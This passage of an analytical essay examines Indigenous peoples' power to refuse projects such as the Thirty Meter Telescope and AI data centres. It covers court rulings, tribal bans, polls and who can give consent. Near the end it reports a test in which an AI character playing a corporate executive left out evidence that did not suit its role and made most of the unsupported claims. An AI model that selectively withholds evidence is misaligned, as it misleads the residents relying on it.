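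On 16 October 2026 the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously reversed her ruling. Justice Wyman Webb held that the 2021 act provides a framework for implementing the Declaration and does not put its articles into force immediately (Mach, 2026, *UNDRIP does not automatically prevail when inconsistent with Canadian law*). Parliament has to resolve any conflict between Canadian law and the Declaration in consultation with Indigenous peoples. Until it does, the commission can follow the existing law on consultation. Lara Koerner-Yeo, a lawyer for Kebaowek, pointed out that the ruling doesn't forbid the commission from considering the Declaration.

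The matter isn't settled. In 2024 the Supreme Court of Canada found that the 2021 act had incorporated the Declaration into Canadian law, and Webb's ruling seems hard to reconcile with that finding. In a case the Gitxaała Nation brought against British Columbia's gold commissioner, a 2025 appeal ruling also held that a provincial act gave the Declaration immediate legal effect. The law firm Torys (2026) read both that ruling and Blackhawk's as holding that no further legislation was necessary. The Supreme Court of Canada will hear the province's appeal, and Kebaowek is taking part. By mid-November 2026 Kebaowek had also turned to that court over its own case, according to another digest from First Peoples Law (2026). Its chief, Lance Haymond, said that reconciliation "remains an empty promise" without consent.

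In a separate 2026 ruling, the Federal Court of Appeal upheld a finding that the environment minister had acted unreasonably in issuing a permit for the landfill under the Species at Risk Act, as Persaud describes in *Federal Court of Appeal Ruling Dismisses the Appeal of Canadian Nuclear Laboratories*. So far, the lack of Kebaowek's consent has been a weaker legal obstacle to the landfill than the protection of wildlife on the site.

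### The argument for a power to refuse

Courts may be reluctant to recognise a power to refuse, but the moral argument for one is fairly simple:

1. A people has the right to govern the land that belongs to it.
2. The right to govern land includes deciding whether outsiders may build on it.
3. A people doesn't really decide if others can overrule it whenever it says no.
4. Nobody else has a better claim to decide about this land.

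If all four are true, outsiders may not build there without the people's agreement.

Few governments would deny the first premise, since most accept some form of self-determination. They argue about which land belongs to a people. A reservation clearly does, but the question is much harder for a valley where a people lived until the army removed them in the 1870s. Advocates and governments often misunderstand each other because advocates have the valley in mind and governments have the reservation in mind. The second premise is hardly controversial, because states and private landowners claim the same right.

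One objection to the third premise is that a people does not need a veto to take part in a real decision, since voters on the losing side of an election have still done so. The best reply is that those voters belong to the body that decides and may win next time, whereas Native Hawaiians in the TMT hearings were parties before a state board and had no vote, however good their arguments. But the premise does not establish the third reading of consent, because a people would still make most of its own decisions under the second. Its refusal would usually stand, and others could overrule it only in rare cases that a neutral court had checked.

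The fourth premise matters most. A state will say that it has the better claim because it represents everyone, including the people concerned. Hawaiians can answer that the state's title goes back to an overthrow and an annexation to which they never agreed. Applied consistently, this answer would undermine the state's authority over roads and schools as well as telescopes, which many people who oppose the TMT would not accept. They could argue more narrowly that a government which gained from taking the land, and would gain again from the project, is a poor judge of its own case. That is a good reason to deny it the final decision, though someone could agree and still give that decision to an independent tribunal.

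The argument is therefore strongest on land that a people already owns and governs.

### Holdouts

Economists worry that anyone with a veto can become a holdout, refusing a project they would be happy with in order to get more money. If a $3 billion campus can't go ahead without one party's signature, that party may demand a very high price for it, and some good projects will collapse while the parties haggle.

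How serious a problem the power to refuse is depends on how many peoples must agree. Suppose a pipeline has to cross the land of nine peoples, and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all nine agree is 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Suppose instead that a data centre could go on the land of any one of nine peoples, and each has only a 10% chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is about 61%. These figures are invented, and real peoples influence each other. But they show why a power to refuse can be a serious problem for a pipeline and a fairly mild one for a data centre, provided the developer asks before committing to a site. A people that asks for too much will then lose the project to somebody else.

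Many people who refuse, such as the kiaʻi who reject any further building on Maunakea, are not holding out for a better price. Outsiders can't always tell who is bargaining, and a developer is naturally tempted to assume that everyone who refuses is.

### The national interest

Governments tend to answer a refusal by saying the country needs the project. The Canadian government has listed the Pacific Link pipeline as a project in the national interest, and nine First Nations have responded with eight court challenges, as NetNewsLedger's *Pacific Link Pipeline Faces Eight Federal Court Challenges from First Nations* (2026) reports. According to the Cherokee Nation's *Report on the Impact of Data Centers on the Economy* (2026), the Trump administration increasingly presents AI infrastructure as a matter of national competitiveness and strategic position against foreign adversaries.

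This argument should sometimes prevail. A country that has produced radioactive waste must put it somewhere, and if every suitable community refuses, the country must overrule one of them or leave the waste where it is. A grid may need a power line that has only one practical route.

A national interest in more computing power doesn't require any particular site. To override a refusal on these grounds, the state should have to show that no other site would do, which would be hard if the developer began with 30 candidates. Speed is a better argument, since a country in a technological race may not want to wait while a company starts again elsewhere. But starting again is quick if the refusal comes early, and the developer usually decides when to ask.

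### Other citizens

A community's neighbours often have something like a veto too, so its power to refuse is less unfair than it can seem. A landowner can decline to sell. In March 2026 the city council of Tulsa, Oklahoma, unanimously adopted a nine-month moratorium on new data centre approvals, which is much like a tribe closing its own land to data centres. The moratorium exempted projects that already had approval, so Tulsa too found it easier to refuse early.

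The complaint has more force when a people claims a say over land that now belongs to others. A Texas company, Quantica Infrastructure, plans a data centre campus called Big Sky on nearly eight square miles of ranchland near Broadview, Montana. The site is outside any reservation, but Krystal Two Bulls of Honor the Earth told Ironcloud (2026), in *Data center near Yellowstone River would cause "irreparable harm," Native activist says*, that it is still traditional territory of the Northern Cheyenne and the Crow. If either people could forbid the campus, ranchers would need permission from a government they have no vote in before selling their own land for a lawful use. Almost all of the United States was once Indigenous land, so the same power would apply almost everywhere.

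Some advocates would accept that conclusion, given how the land changed hands. A more limited position seems easier to defend. It would give a people full power to refuse projects on land it owns or governs. Where a project elsewhere threatens a sacred place, treaty rights or water the people depends on, the state could override a refusal only for strong reasons. Maunakea falls somewhere between these two cases. The state holds title to the summit, but only in trust, and no private owner would lose anything if Hawaiians could refuse. The case for such a power is therefore stronger there than at Broadview.

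### Taking consent back

Banks would be unlikely to lend money for a data centre if a people could withdraw its consent at any time, but if consent were permanent, the members who agreed in 2026 would bind their grandchildren to a facility they might hate.

Cases where the developer is at fault are easier. If a people agreed because the developer hid the water figures, it never gave informed consent and so has none to withdraw. Consent to 200 megawatts doesn't cover 400. If the operator breaks the agreed limits and won't return to them, the people should be able to end the agreement, provided its terms allowed for this.

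Withdrawing consent is a harder question when nobody has broken a promise and the people have just changed their minds. By then the owner has paid for the building and workers depend on it, so it seems unfair to make them bear the whole loss. The simplest solution is to give consent for a fixed term. On Maunakea, the end of the observatory leases in 2033 would be a natural date for asking Hawaiians whether the telescopes should stay, unless MKSOA extends the leases. Opponents of those telescopes aren't withdrawing consent, though, since the state never asked for it in 1968. Data centres could have much shorter terms, because their owners replace the computers long before the buildings wear out. A review just before they buy new ones would put less money at risk.

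A contract could also set a fee for ending the lease early. According to the Cherokee Nation's report, some model agreements between developers and host communities charge a company an exit fee if it closes its data centre early. The parties could also agree on a fee that the people would pay to end the lease early, which would fall each year as the owner recovers its investment. Poorer peoples might never be able to afford this fee, so the lease would also need a fixed term.

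### Consultation and control in American law

American law uses both the weakest and the strongest readings of consent. The National Historic Preservation Act requires federal agencies to consider a project's effects on historic places before they fund, license or approve it. The agency must consult any tribe or Native Hawaiian organisation that attaches religious or cultural importance to one of those places, even if the place is far from the tribe's reservation. The agency usually seeks an agreement on how to avoid or reduce the harm, but if the talks fail, it can still approve the project once it has completed the procedure.

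The duty also falls only on federal agencies. A company that builds on private land, with a county's zoning approval and a state air permit, may never need a federal decision. USET's *Tribal Concerns Regarding U.S. Data Center Expansion* (2026), a presentation to the heritage committee of an association of tribes, lists insufficient government-to-government consultation among the main problems. In *Big Tech Is Trampling Native Treaty Rights to Build Data Centers* (2026), Ironcloud accuses the developer of Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre complex in New Mexico for Oracle and OpenAI, of bypassing tribal consultation. The article is advocacy, and whether the developer broke any law would depend partly on which permits the project needs and who issues them.

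On its own trust land, by contrast, a tribe can decline to grant the lease a developer needs, for any reason or none. The federal government, which holds the title, generally has to approve the lease as well, but its approval doesn't replace the tribe's consent. Congress could change this by statute, but companies, counties and state governors have no power to do so.

### Moratoria and bans

Several tribes have used this power against data centres in general, before a developer has invested in a project. Mongabay lists moratoria by the Seminole Nation of Oklahoma, the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians and the Sault Ste. Marie Tribe of Chippewa Indians. Journalists don't always distinguish a moratorium, which is a pause, from a ban, which has no end date. KGOU's *Cherokee Nation bans hyperscale data centers on tribally owned, trust lands* (2026) calls the Seminole measure a ban.

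Turtle Talk notes that some tribes want a moratorium so that they can study data centres and write a policy. Such a tribe may still consent later, and it will know more if it does. A general refusal spares members from fighting over each new proposal and leaves fewer chances for private deals under non-disclosure agreements. But the tribe may never hear an offer it would have liked, especially under a measure like the Seminole one, which forbids even discussions.

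In Montana, the Northern Cheyenne Tribal Council voted unanimously in October 2026 to ban data centres on tribal land. In August, the Fort Peck Tribes had barred their officials from projects involving data centre developers. The Crow Tribe, which neighbours the Northern Cheyenne, has taken no official position and is still willing to hear proposals, Ironcloud reports. Tribes' responses to data centres therefore differ even within one state. The Northern Cheyenne ban also doesn't apply to Big Sky, because Broadview isn't on tribal land.

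### Did the Cherokee Nation ban data centres?

The Cherokee Nation published its task force's report on 5 August 2026, according to its page *Data Center Task Force* (2026). Headlines such as TechRadar's *Cherokee Nation joins list of tribes banning data centers on tribal lands* followed. But Principal Chief Chuck Hoskin Jr. had said the tribe would not support hyperscale centres on its reservation "without proper consultation", which sounds more like a condition than a ban.

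The Cherokee Nation bans hyperscale data centres on tribally owned and trust lands, according to its own announcement, Anadisgoi's *Cherokee Nation issues data center task force report new policy actions*. Elsewhere in the reservation, the tribe will not consider supporting a project unless the developer consults it robustly about cultural and natural resources and involves the community throughout.

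By KGOU's figures, the ban covers only about 1.5% of the reservation. The tribe has a little over 62,000 acres of trust land and owns about 5,100 acres outright, out of some 4.4 million acres. Adding the 46,000 acres of restricted land, which mostly belongs to individual citizens and which the announcement doesn't mention, would raise the share to about 2.6%.

The tribe was also giving up little. The Cherokee Nation's report says the tribe was unlikely to use its trust land for data centres anyway, because such land is scarce and needed for housing services, farming, recreation and access to cultural places. The large projects in the reservation are all on other people's land. Google has run a data centre in Pryor for years, and two other data centres, Project Clydesdale near Owasso and Project Mustang in Claremore, are under development. Claremore approved Mustang in May 2026, and the new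 policy would not have allowed the tribe to stop it.

So the headlines are accurate about land the tribe controls, but for about 98% of the reservation the policy is a demand for early consultation. The tribe has some political influence to back that demand, because it is the largest in the country and has close relations with state and federal officials, and a developer might want to avoid its opposition. But it can't compel a developer to consult. According to the report, tribes also often learn of projects late. A 2026 Oklahoma law fines developers $1,500 a day if they fail to notify nearby landowners and local officials within 60 days of buying land for a large project, so even a developer who complies may give notice only after the purchase.

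The policy has some support. Of 1,593 citizens who answered the task force's survey, 64% opposed building hyperscale centres in the reservation, 14% were in favour and the rest were unsure. People chose whether to respond through the tribe's online portal, so opponents may be overrepresented, though probably not by enough to hide a majority in favour. Hoskin had sounded more open a month earlier, when he told the New York Times that the tribe didn't want to be "on the sidelines", according to Tribal Business News.

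### What Indigenous leaders asked for in July 2026

The speakers at the UN Expert Mechanism's meeting in July 2026 also wanted different things. Rochelle Diver, a citizen of the Fond du Lac Band of Lake Superior Ojibwe who works for the International Indian Treaty Council, asked for support for a moratorium on data centres and called the situation urgent. Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway said that large data centres already put great pressure on Sámi territory. She asked for a conversation about "priorities and limits" that included the Sámi. Aluki Kotierk, the Inuk chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, objected that developers often take resources from Indigenous lands without the peoples' "meaningful participation or consent". Delegates also said that AI developers should need consent to use Indigenous knowledge, and they considered this as important as protecting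 land and water.

A people that takes part in a decision may have the power to veto it, or may only be allowed to speak. The Māori organisation Te Kāhui Raraunga has done more than ask to take part. It brings together leaders of 85 tribal nations every quarter, and has produced advice on what to consider before signing an agreement for a data centre. This work helps peoples use whatever power they have, but it doesn't give them the power to refuse.

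The effect of a moratorium depends on whom it would bind. In Alberta, the Woodland Cree First Nation plans a 650-megawatt data centre powered by an idle power plant and holds a 51% stake in it, Mongabay reports. If governments halted all data centres, they would overrule the Woodland Cree, just as a forced approval would overrule the Northern Cheyenne. A moratorium that applied only where a people had not yet agreed would avoid this, but it would amount to a power to refuse.

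## Whose consent counts

A people can use a power to refuse only if it has some way of making that decision. The Cherokee Nation could close its trust land to hyperscale data centres because it has a government that makes such decisions. Native Hawaiians have no federally recognised government, so no single body could have said yes or no to the Thirty Meter Telescope on their behalf.

### A people without a recognised government

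The United States had formal relations with 575 tribal governments in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Recognition of Tribes* (2026). The standard procedure for federal recognition covers only the continental United States, so it excludes Hawaiians. The Department of the Interior created a separate procedure for them in 2016, but the Research Service notes that they remain divided on whether to seek recognition.

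In the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Trust Relationship between the United States and the Native Hawaiian Community* (2025), the department's chief lawyer argued that hundreds of federal laws and programmes already amount to a political relationship with Hawaiians, and that this relationship supports a Hawaiian government with a status like a tribe's. But the department's *Procedures for Reestablishing a Formal Government-to-Government Relationship with the Native Hawaiian Community* apply only if Hawaiians themselves form "a unified government" that then asks for recognition.

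Under the section of the rule headed *What does it mean for the Secretary to grant a request?*, recognition would make the new government the "sole representative sovereign government" of the Native Hawaiian community. A developer would then know whom to ask for consent, but the government would also make agreements in the name of Hawaiians who had opposed it. Some Hawaiians reject recognition altogether because they regard Hawaiʻi as a country under occupation and think accepting a tribe's status would mean accepting American rule.

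The organisation Naʻi Aupuni planned a four-week convention on self-government for February 2016, with at least 154 delegates. Opponents challenged it in court. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that Hawaiians supported the convention by 48% to 45% in a poll that winter.

It isn't obvious who should vote on Maunakea, either. Federal law uses two definitions of a Hawaiian. One includes anyone descended from the people who lived in the islands before 1778, and the other, used for homesteads on trust land, requires at least half Hawaiian ancestry. A vote could also be limited to Hawaiians on Hawaiʻi Island, or to families whose customs are tied to the mountain. Kahanamoku and colleagues want the consent of "cultural knowledge holders", who might well answer differently from Hawaiians as a whole.

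Whoever chooses which of these groups must consent could decide the result. In *Canadian Astronomy on Maunakea*, Neilson and Lawler (2019) therefore tell their fellow astronomers that they have no right to define consent or to "manufacture" it. Hawaiians would have to settle the question themselves, which is hard because they lack the institutions to do so.

### The Office of Hawaiian Affairs changes its position

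The nearest thing to a representative body was the Office of Hawaiian Affairs (OHA), a state agency with nine elected trustees. Only Hawaiians could vote for them until 2000, when the US Supreme Court ruled in *Rice v. Cayetano* that a state may not restrict an election by ancestry. All registered voters in Hawaiʻi can now vote for the trustees, and most aren't Hawaiian.

In 2009 the trustees voted to support Maunakea as the site for the TMT. They withdrew that support on 30 April 2015, the same month as the first blockade. Civil Beat's *OHA Board Rescinds Support for Thirty Meter Telescope* (2015) reports that the decision followed nearly four hours of testimony. One trustee, Peter Apo, said the board had learned more since 2009, including about how the state and university managed the mountain, and wanted to review the documents again.

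The original motion also declared that OHA opposed the telescope, but the trustees removed those words. *OHA stops short of opposing TMT* (Caron, 2015) gives a first-hand account of the reasons. Apo feared that the university, the state land department and the TMT's backers would shut OHA out of later talks. He also saw a chance to renegotiate how the state manages its trust lands in general. Three of the seven trustees present wanted outright opposition, and four preferred Apo's approach.

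The trustees then passed the weaker motion six to one, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OHA trustees vote to rescind support of Thirty Meter Telescope*. Dan Ahuna, who had led the push for opposition, answered "kanalua", meaning undecided or doubtful, when called to vote. Many Hawaiians in the room were angry or disappointed.

The TMT's backers replied that the vote did not affect their legal right to build. Kealoha Pisciotta wondered what the change meant in practice. OHA could express or withdraw support, but it had no power to stop the project.

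In 2009 the telescope's backers had the support of the Office of Hawaiian Affairs (OHA), the most representative Hawaiian body available. That support is evidence of good faith, but it falls short of consent. OHA is part of the state that would issue the permit, and people who aren't Hawaiian help choose its trustees. The trustees also gave their support before the environmental impact statement came out in May 2010, so they can't have been fully informed.

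OHA had also run an online survey before the 2015 vote. Of the Hawaiians who answered, 68% said they would think badly of the agency's work for Hawaiians if it reaffirmed its support for the site. Nearly 8,000 people took part, but they chose to respond during a protest, and the question was as much about OHA as about the telescope. The survey is better evidence that the trustees no longer represented the views of Hawaiians following the dispute than of what all Hawaiians thought.

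### What the polls found

Both sides have cited polls of Native Hawaiians. Supporters can point to a March 2018 poll in which 72% favoured the TMT, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Kahanamoku and colleagues cite a September 2019 poll in which they say only 27% did. For context, the Star-Advertiser's January 2016 report gives two other statewide polls, and Civil Beat (2019) ran a third.

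| Poll | Who paid for it | Native Hawaiians for the TMT | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | TMT's backers | 44% | 49% |
| January 2016 | Star-Advertiser | 39% | 59% |
| March 2018 | Star-Advertiser | 72% | 23% |
| August 2019 | Civil Beat | 44% | 48% |
| September 2019 | Star-Advertiser | 27% | 62% |

The 72% comes from a small group. The pollster, Mason-Dixon, interviewed 800 registered voters, and Kahanamoku and colleagues report that only 78 of them were Native Hawaiian. The margin of error for a simple random sample is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave a particular answer and n is the number of people asked. With p at 0.72 and n at 78, the margin is about ten percentage points. If the 78 were typical of Native Hawaiian voters, support among those voters was probably between 62% and 82%.

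The September 2019 poll was better designed for this purpose because Mason-Dixon separately surveyed 400 Hawaiian registered voters, with a margin of error of about five points. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that 62% of them opposed the telescope. Its article gives no figure for Hawaiian supporters and does not quote the question. If the 27% figure for support is also right, about 11% were undecided or didn't answer. The 27% is more accurately described as a share of Hawaiian registered voters than of all Native Hawaiians.

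Support fell by 45 points between the two polls, with a margin of error of about 11 points on that difference, so chance alone can't explain it. The same company ran both polls, which makes a change of method a less likely explanation. Between the two polls, police arrested elders on the mountain. Colin Moore, a political scientist at the University of Hawaiʻi, credited "the brilliance of the protest campaign" and suggested that many Hawaiians had heard its message from people they knew and trusted.

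Kahanamoku and colleagues write that Hawaiian support has fallen significantly over the life of the project. It was lower in September 2019 than in 2015, but it didn't fall steadily. The 72% stands out from the other statewide results, though a June 2016 poll of Oʻahu voters also found most Hawaiians there in favour, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. The drop from 44% to 27% in about six weeks of 2019 may partly reflect a change of pollster. Civil Beat's margin of 2.7 points applies to all 1,367 voters it surveyed, so the margin for the Hawaiians among them must be wider.

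The safest conclusion is that the Hawaiians surveyed were divided throughout, leaned against the telescope in four of these five polls, and mostly opposed it by late 2019. A March 2020 poll for the TMT's backers found 61% of all residents in favour. About 110 of the 504 respondents were Hawaiian, but the Honolulu Star-Advertiser gave no separate result for them. All these polls predate the proposal to build on the old Caltech site.

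### Why a poll is not consent

People on both sides have dismissed polls that went against them. When most Hawaiians seemed to favour the TMT in 2018, Pisciotta said the question was not a popularity contest. Governor Ige said the same in September 2019, after support had dropped.

A poll can't establish an Indigenous people's consent. It collects private answers over the phone, often from people who haven't discussed the matter or read anything about it. Respondents can't ask for more information, propose a different site or attach conditions. Whoever pays for the poll chooses the question and the date, so a developer that treated polls as consent could repeat them until it liked the result. Article 18 of the UN Declaration gives Indigenous peoples the right to take part in decisions through representatives they have chosen by their own procedures, but in a poll the pollster selects who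 takes part.

These polls also covered only people living in Hawaiʻi, so they left out Hawaiians who had moved away. Most were limited to registered voters, which excluded anyone who won't register with a state they consider illegitimate. Moore thought the September poll understated opposition because young people are less likely to answer the phone. In Civil Beat's poll of all voters, 74% of those aged 50 or over supported the telescope, while 54% of younger voters opposed it.

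Gordon Squires, a vice president of the TMT project, discounted the September result for a different reason. He said it reflected issues beyond the telescope, including some Hawaiians' desire for self-determination and past mismanagement of the mountain. He was probably right, since 83% of residents in the March 2020 poll agreed that the protest was really about larger issues, such as the overthrow of the kingdom. But the right to consent comes from self-determination, so a Hawaiian who refuses the telescope because Hawaiians had no power to decide about it has a relevant reason.

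Because a poll isn't a consent process, the 62% who opposed the telescope in one did not formally refuse it. Kahanamoku and colleagues argue that the variety of Hawaiian views shows there is "no broad consent". That seems correct, because the developer needs permission and a divided people has not given it. Neilson and Lawler infer the lack of consent from the protest camp, which is weaker evidence because a camp shows how strongly some people feel, not what the whole people would decide.

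Under a rule that requires an actual yes, Hawaiians can't approve even a project that most of them have come to want if they have no accepted way to settle their differences. The state's alternative, making the decision itself, was worse for them. A temporary Hawaiian assembly for this one question might work, if Hawaiians designed it and TIO promised in advance to accept a refusal. The history of Naʻi Aupuni suggests that even this would be slow and might end up in court.

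### Peoples with governments of their own

The Muscogee (Creek) Nation had institutions for making such a decision. Its National Council voted against rezoning tribal farmland, siding with citizens who had objected to the strain on water infrastructure, the loss of farming and the lack of community consent, IC Magazine reports.

A yes vote despite the protests would have been a harder case, but it would still have counted as the nation's consent if the council had followed its own rules and known what it was approving. Elected governments often make unpopular decisions, and it would be odd to hold tribal governments to a higher standard than a city council. The angry citizens could then have tried to replace the council members, as voters elsewhere do. Neither a developer nor outside campaigners should be able to overturn a tribal council's decision by finding a few hundred citizens who disagree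 with it.

This defence depends on the council having the facts. The executive's non-disclosure agreements kept those facts from the Muscogee council, so a yes vote might have followed the rules without being informed. Dealing with the right government isn't enough if the developer discloses its plans to only part of that government.

It is less clear whose consent counts when the site lies outside a people's land. The LeChee Chapter opposed the data centre in neighbouring Page, Arizona, but a chapter is a local unit of the Navajo Nation and doesn't decide for all of it. Suppose the Navajo Nation's government, far away in Window Rock, supported the data centre for the jobs. The nation would have the better legal claim to speak for Navajos, but the people of LeChee would live with the noise and any effect on their water. A sensible agreement would need both, and the Navajo Nation would have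 to decide how much weight to give LeChee.

In northern Alberta, the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation is contesting Wonder Valley, a multibillion-dollar data centre and industrial park that the investor Kevin O'Leary is promoting. The site is in the territory of Treaty 8, an 1899 agreement between the Crown and First Nations. In February 2026, IC Magazine quoted the nation's chief, Sheldon Sunshine, as saying "There has been no consultation" and that the treaty allows everyone to share the land. The magazine sympathises with Indigenous campaigns and includes no response from the company or the province. Under Canadian law, the Crown has the duty to consult, so the chief's complaint, if accurate, is at least as serious for the government as for O'Leary.

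Treaty rights to hunt, fish and trap extend well beyond reserves, so Sturgeon Lake can have a claim to the site without owning it. But Treaty 8 covers many First Nations, and they don't all want the same thing. The Woodland Cree, also in northern Alberta, are planning their own data centre. A developer could look for a First Nation that likes its plans, sign an agreement with it and announce that it had Indigenous support. Because one nation's agreement can't replace another's, the developer should first identify every nation whose rights the project would affect, then ask each of them for consent, even those it expects to refuse.

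### Asking AI models instead of residents

A developer that finds all this too slow could be tempted to poll AI models that play the part of local residents, a much quicker method proposed in *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (Wu, Han and Ren, 2025). The paper reasonably aims to give developers a cheap way to learn about local concerns early, since ordinary polls are expensive and public hearings often take place after the main commitments have been made.

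Wu and colleagues began with a county's census figures, which give the number of people in each age group, income band and so on. They used a standard statistical method to turn these separate totals into plausible combinations, such as a married homeowner in her fifties who works in construction, and created 1,000 of these imaginary residents for each poll. They gave a language model each resident's profile, facts about the county and a description of a 100-megawatt data centre, and had it answer 13 questions. The polls cost $36.20 in total.

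In Taylor County, Texas, 43.6% of the residents simulated with OpenAI's GPT-5 supported the data centre, and most of the rest were neutral. Support was only 9.7% among simulated residents of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else in the world. The main worries in both counties were water use and utility bills, which were also among the most persuasive arguments against data centres in the news outlet Heatmap's national poll of real voters.

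That is a fairly weak test, since anyone who reads the news could guess that people worry about water and bills. Wu and colleagues had planned to correct the results against a small survey of real residents but couldn't afford it, so nobody knows how close 43.6% is to the opinion of Taylor County.

The choice of model also changed the answers so much that a developer could get the opinion it wanted by choosing the right one. When GPT-5 played the residents of Taylor County, 20% of them expected the project to be good for the economy. When Alibaba's Qwen-Max played them, 91% did. Distrust of the government's ability to regulate the project was 40% with GPT-5 and almost zero with Qwen-Max.

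Predicting an answer isn't the same as getting permission, even though newer models might predict much better and calibration against real surveys would help. If you are sure that your neighbour would lend you her car, you still have to ask before you take it. Wu and colleagues accept that synthetic opinions may not replace a community's voices, and they present the method as a way to start discussions earlier.

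They also suggest using the results to help choose sites, which could do harm. They think Taylor County's greater support may be due to its lower incomes and smaller job market. A company that used such predictions to find places with little resistance might be led to poorer communities, and could build there before asking anyone. The method also works by county, so a small tribe would make up only a few of the 1,000 imaginary residents, and a people whose land crosses a county line would be split between two polls.

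AI can help residents without answering for them. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026, *EJAI*) built a system that combines a map of data centres with a chatbot that cites its sources and points out missing evidence. Two AI characters, an environmental advocate and a corporate executive, argue about the same material. Fifteen people tried the system while preparing for an imaginary town hall meeting. Some found the arguments useful as practice, but one described the two AIs as "stock character[s]". In a separate test, the executive left out evidence that didn't suit its role and made most of the unsupported claims.

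Pačes-Wiles and colleagues warn that their system "cannot replace direct civic participation or community consent". They were not responding to the polling proposal, but their warning applies even more strongly to it, because their system leaves the judgement to the resident, while a poll of AI models produces a judgement without any resident taking part.

### Indigenous peoples and local communities

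Asking everyone who lives near a site and counting them equally would treat Indigenous peoples and other residents as one group, though it might seem simpler. International conservation agreements often group them too, with the phrase "Indigenous peoples and local communities". In 2023 the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, the Expert Mechanism and the UN special rapporteur on Indigenous rights jointly asked governments and UN agencies to stop combining the two.

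Their concern is partly about the level of protection. International law gives Indigenous peoples rights to self-determination and to their lands. It has no settled definition of a local community and gives local communities no comparable rights. If an agreement treats the two groups alike, governments may give both the weaker protection, usually consultation.

In Civil Beat's August 2019 poll, voters across Hawaiʻi supported the TMT by 64% to 31%, and a majority on Hawaiʻi Island did too, but Native Hawaiians opposed it by 48% to 44%. If the state had treated all residents as a single community and held a vote that month, the telescope would probably have won easily. Descendants of people who arrived after the overthrow of the Hawaiian kingdom would have helped outvote Native Hawaiians on the use of land taken from that kingdom.

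A long-established community with its own institutions and collective land can have a claim close to that of an Indigenous people, even if it didn't arrive first. In *Saramaka People v. Suriname* (2007), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights required consent for large projects with a major impact on the territory of the Saramaka, whose ancestors were Africans who had escaped slavery. The Saramaka had governed themselves there for centuries under their own customs. Suburban residents beside a proposed data centre usually have no such claim, even if they strongly oppose the plan.

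### What other neighbours can do

Non-Indigenous neighbours have some ways to influence or stop a project, mostly through local government. The AI Now Institute's *Siting*, a guide for people who want to restrict data centres, recommends zoning rules that allow them only in areas for heavy industry. Prince William County, Virginia, for example, bans them from agricultural districts. The institute admits that industrial zones are often next to Black neighbourhoods and other marginalised communities, so a rule that protects farmland can move data centres closer to people with less influence.

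Zoning hearings give neighbours a chance to speak, and courts sometimes enforce the procedure strictly. When Prince William County rezoned land near the Manassas battlefield for 37 data centres, residents sued. A judge overturned the decision because the county had not made available the plans mentioned in its public notices. As with the TMT's first permit, opponents won because officials had broken procedural rules, and the judge did not say that residents had a right to refuse.

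Local officials can refuse, but a developer may sue. In September 2025 the township board in Saline, Michigan, voted four to one against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for a data centre. The developer sued immediately, and the two sides reached a settlement that lets the project go ahead on 250 acres and keeps the rest as farmland or open land. The developer also agreed to pay $14 million for farmland preservation, community investment and fire services, and to restore the site if the data centre closes.

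The settlement includes much of what communities try to get through a host agreement, a contract in which a developer offers money or accepts limits in return for local support. The terms may well be good. But the township first refused and agreed only after a lawsuit, so it's hard to say how freely it accepted them. A tribe that declines to lease its own trust land is in a much stronger position.

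Some governments have paused approvals while they write rules. Pačes-Wiles and colleagues report that the council in Raleigh, North Carolina, voted 7 to 1 in October 2026 for a six-month pause on certain large data centres. Durham County adopted a nine-month pause and Orange County a one-year pause. Charlotte extended its existing pause, which could now last until October 2027.

Residents can also vote on data centres directly. On 3 November 2026, residents of ten states voted on 41 local measures, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

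A local vote comes closer to consent than a poll. Everyone knows in advance who may vote, both sides can campaign, and the result can have legal force. Native Hawaiians have never had a vote of this kind on the TMT. A local vote is limited, however, to people inside the town boundary, which seldom matches the area a data centre affects. A vote in Page would leave out people across the boundary in LeChee. Where Indigenous people do live inside the town, other residents can usually outvote them.

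## Whether early consent makes a facility more legitimate or longer lasting

The case for early consent has so far rested mostly on rights. Some people also argue, plausibly but on thin evidence, that a developer who asks for consent early ends up with a facility that its hosts accept and that lasts. Gutierrez (2026), in *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers*, tells data centre developers that involving communities from the outset "materially reduces siting risk". If so, even a company that cares nothing for Indigenous rights has a reason to ask.

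### Legitimacy and durability

A decision is legitimate in one sense if those it affects accept that the right people made it in the right way, even if they dislike the result. In another sense, it is legitimate if the right people did make it in the right way, whatever anyone thinks. Researchers can look for acceptance in surveys, votes and protests, but these can't establish legitimacy in the second sense, which depends on an argument about who had the right to decide.

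People's acceptance of a project doesn't always match whether it is justified. Residents may be happy with a project because the developer hid its water figures from them. Someone who loses a fair vote may never accept the result.

A facility is durable if its owner builds it and keeps it running without a dispute stopping it, moving it or reopening the decision. A data centre's closure because its tenant went bankrupt does not count against its durability. Legitimacy applies to decisions, so a people's refusal can be entirely legitimate even though it leaves no facility to assess for durability.

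The state leased the summit of Maunakea in 1968 without asking Hawaiians for consent, but the older observatories ran for decades, and most are still there. Their owners faced few consequences. The TMT's owners have faced far more, because kiaʻi object to the earlier use of the mountain as well as to the new telescope. Daniel and colleagues describe similar tensions at Kitt Peak and Mount Graham, two observatory sites in Arizona, and say that such disputes have given host communities a poor opinion of scientific projects. Skipping consent may therefore still produce a durable facility, but lead to disputes for later builders.

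Some data centres are also going ahead without acceptance. The township board in Saline, Michigan, voted against rezoning farmland for one, then settled the developer's lawsuit. Fortune (2026) reports that construction of the $16 billion project has begun. It is much too early to say whether the data centre will last.

An undisputed site doesn't guarantee that a facility will be built, either. NSF's *US ELT External Evaluation Panel Report* (2024) found that the Giant Magellan Telescope, the TMT's rival for federal money, had an available site in Chile and no problems with construction permits. That doesn't prove that everyone nearby agreed to the telescope, but nobody was blocking access to the site. The project still needed about $1.6 billion from NSF, and the panel warned that without the money it could face long delays or cancellation.

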